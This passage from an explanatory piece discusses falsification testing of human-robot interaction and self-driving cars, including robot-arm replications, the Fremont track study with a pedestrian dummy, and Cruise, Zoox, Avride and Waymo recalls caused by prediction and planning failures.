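The last column matters most for falsification. In the main package experiment, the search moved only the packages, and the simulated person followed a fixed rule. When the search could also change the person's speed and how reliably she chose the best route, CMA-MAE did as well as the better of the two predictor methods. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that these changes affect her path much more than moving a package does, so the outcome is harder to predict. The predictor helped in the joystick task, where the search also varied the user's path, but it took more computing time because each simulation was quick. In the main package experiment, it saved both time and simulations.

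Bhatt and colleagues then recreated four scenarios from the package task with a real robot arm. A user copied the simulated person's movements while a camera tracked her hand.

| Scenario | Was the robot's guess wrong? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sets off for the package that the person wants | Yes, until it was too late | Long detour |
| The robot gives 90% probability to the wrong package | Yes | Little delay |
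| The arm nears the limit of its joints and has to replan | No | Long delay |
| The person and the robot both need the last package | Not the cause | Long wait |

They present all four as reproduced, but do not report how many attempts each one took or how closely the timings matched. Only the first shows a wrong prediction really hurting the team's performance, and there the team lost time but did not have a collision.

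The robot made that detour because it weighed every package the person might go to, not just the most likely one. It still had to stamp packages 1 and 2, and package 2 was closer. If the person went to package 1 or 3, the robot's best choice was package 2. Suppose it gave probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the person going to packages 1, 2 and 3. Its most likely guess, package 2, would be right, but it would still head mainly for package 2 because the other two add up to 60%. The person had already labelled package 1, so the robot was apparently giving weight to a trip she had no reason to make.

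Recreating a failure on the real robot shows that it does not come from a fault in the simulator. During development, such faults had led the search to find "failures" at places that the real arm could reach but the simulated one could not. But when a user copies a prescribed movement, this does not show that anyone would move that way unprompted. Bhatt and colleagues did not let people use the robot freely because the failures are so rare that a study would need a very large number of participants. Participants in the RIGID study chose their own movements, but only in virtual reality.

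User studies also cover few environments. Nikolaidis describes a hypothetical kitchen robot that performs well in a study and is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink. The user forgets to empty a pot of boiling water. The robot picks up the pot, reaches towards the stove and drops it, because the pot is too heavy to hold at that distance. A study in a kitchen with the stove beside the sink would not have revealed this failure.

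### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the same step with a full-sized car. It ran Apollo, an open-source self-driving program that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then continues. Three numbers describe her behaviour:

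- when she starts walking, from 7 to 15 seconds after the car sets off
- how far she walks before hesitating, from 4 to 7 metres
- how long she hesitates, from 1 to 3 seconds

These ranges serve as the error bound, but Fremont and colleagues chose them by hand, not from measurements of real pedestrians. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated it. Fremont and colleagues call this falsification, but they drew the three numbers at random and did not use the robustness value to direct the search.

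They picked seven cases and ran them at a test site in California, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Setting up took about eight people half a day.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.

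Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. That percentage counts runs. Two such cases were run eight times in total, and five runs were unsafe, including at least one of each case. If the runs were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The simulation was still informative, because only one of the 15 runs it had marked as safe was unsafe on the track.

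The simulator was much less reliable about individual runs. In the one surprise failure, the smallest distance was 1.94 metres on the track and 5.85 metres in simulation. Five runs of another case gave smallest distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore repeated four runs in simulation with the timings recorded on the track. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths still differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds. They conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

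Replaying the car's internal data suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. Four were planning failures, in which the car kept switching between giving way and going first. The collision was a perception failure, because the car lost track of the dummy for at least a second. Only one was caused by a wrong prediction. The car predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it, so it treated moving forward as safe.

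Each of the two cases that were unsafe in simulation failed for different reasons in different runs, although to a bystander all six runs would have looked like a car misjudging a pedestrian. A failure that recurs on the track may therefore have a different cause than it did in the simulator, and fixing one cause may leave the other in place.

The dummy also could not react. A real pedestrian might have stepped back when the car crept towards her, or hurried across.

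### Two crashes after a wrong prediction

Nobody controls how other drivers behave on public roads. In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a few of these reports describe a wrong prediction.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, recalled the software in 80 self-driving cars after a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another vehicle was approaching at about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise car predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver went straight on and hit the rear of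 the stopped car. *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that the crash injured two people.

Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they operated. On 6 July it released an update that improved the cars' predictions, then gradually allowed the turns again. The company determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The police considered the other driver most at fault, but the crash still violates a specification that the cars must never touch.

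The crash involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A passenger car was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right. But the driver stopped to let it pass. In a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Zoox said that the robotaxi braked hard but could no longer avoid contact. No one was injured.

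The recall covered 270 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox calls the error an "inaccurately confident prediction". Within two days, the company had found in simulation that the problem arose only above 40 miles per hour, and it resumed driverless service in slower areas. By 17 April it had updated every vehicle. The report does not explain how the new software predicts differently.

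In the lane-change study, the car fails because it expects a driver to yield and she does not. In both of these crashes, the car instead expected a conflict that did not happen, and got in the way by trying to avoid it. The driver in Las Vegas was more cautious than predicted. A tester who tried only aggressive drivers would have missed this failure, and so would a designer who assumed that a car is safe if it prepares for the most threatening prediction. The robotaxi needed a plan that worked whether the other car stopped or kept going.

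### Cases from 2026

The closest case from 2026 concerns Avride, another self-driving car company. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation into 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In some of them, the car changed lanes into the path of another vehicle. In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without yielding. The company planned to update them all by the end of the month.

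This resembles the lane-change study, but the published summary does not include the cars' predictions. The cars may have expected other drivers to make room, failed to detect them, or detected them and planned badly. The track study shows that identifying which of these happened requires the car's internal data.

Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the software could treat the robotaxi as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. That is arguably a mistake about what the bus driver wanted, although Waymo does not call it a prediction error. The company reported no collisions.

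Waymo said it had fully installed a correction by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A software update is therefore weak evidence that a company has solved the problem. In the Cruise and Zoox recall reports, the evidence that the updates worked comes from the companies themselves.

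Several other recalls in 2026 involved faults that a search over human behaviour would not find, because they had nothing to do with predicting drivers. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns Waymo cars on flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns Zoox robotaxis that might not respond to heavy smoke.

### What a recall report leaves out

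The Cruise and Zoox reports show that wrong predictions cause real crashes, but not how wrong the predictions were. Working that out with the theorem by Sadigh and colleagues would require the learned rewards of what the driver did and of what the car predicted, since the error in the reward function must be more than half the difference between them. The reports give neither number, and the companies' human models may not use rewards at all.

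The published account fits either a poor human model or a planner that ignored a likely alternative, and even two probabilities from Cruise's model would help tell which. Suppose the model gave a probability of 90% to the right turn and 1% to going straight. If probability is proportional to exp(R), and each manoeuvre counts as a single action, the rewards differ by ln(90), or about 4.5. To include what the driver did, the error bound would have to exceed half of that, 2.25, which is more than 20 times the 0.1 measured in the lane-change study. That would suggest a poor human model. If the model had instead given 50% to the turn and 40% to going straight, a bound of just over 0.11 would have been enough, which would suggest that the planner ignored a likely alternative.

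NHTSA's Cruise report is unusual in giving the number of times the car had been in the same situation. The crash was the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. If the turns were independent, a single crash is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 4.9 million. The rate of wrong predictions is higher, because a car that wrongly expects another vehicle to turn right usually doesn't crash, as the other vehicle is slower or further away. No recall report counts the wrong predictions that don't end in a crash.

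Crash records also cover only what drivers happened to do. If nobody has stopped halfway through a merge in front of a particular car, its crash record can't show how it would respond. Each update changes the controller, so years of records may come from software that is no longer on the road.

An engineer can still use a crash record to check an error bound, by calculating whether the bound allows what the other driver did just before the crash. If it does not, a search within that bound could have found no failures even though the car went on to crash.
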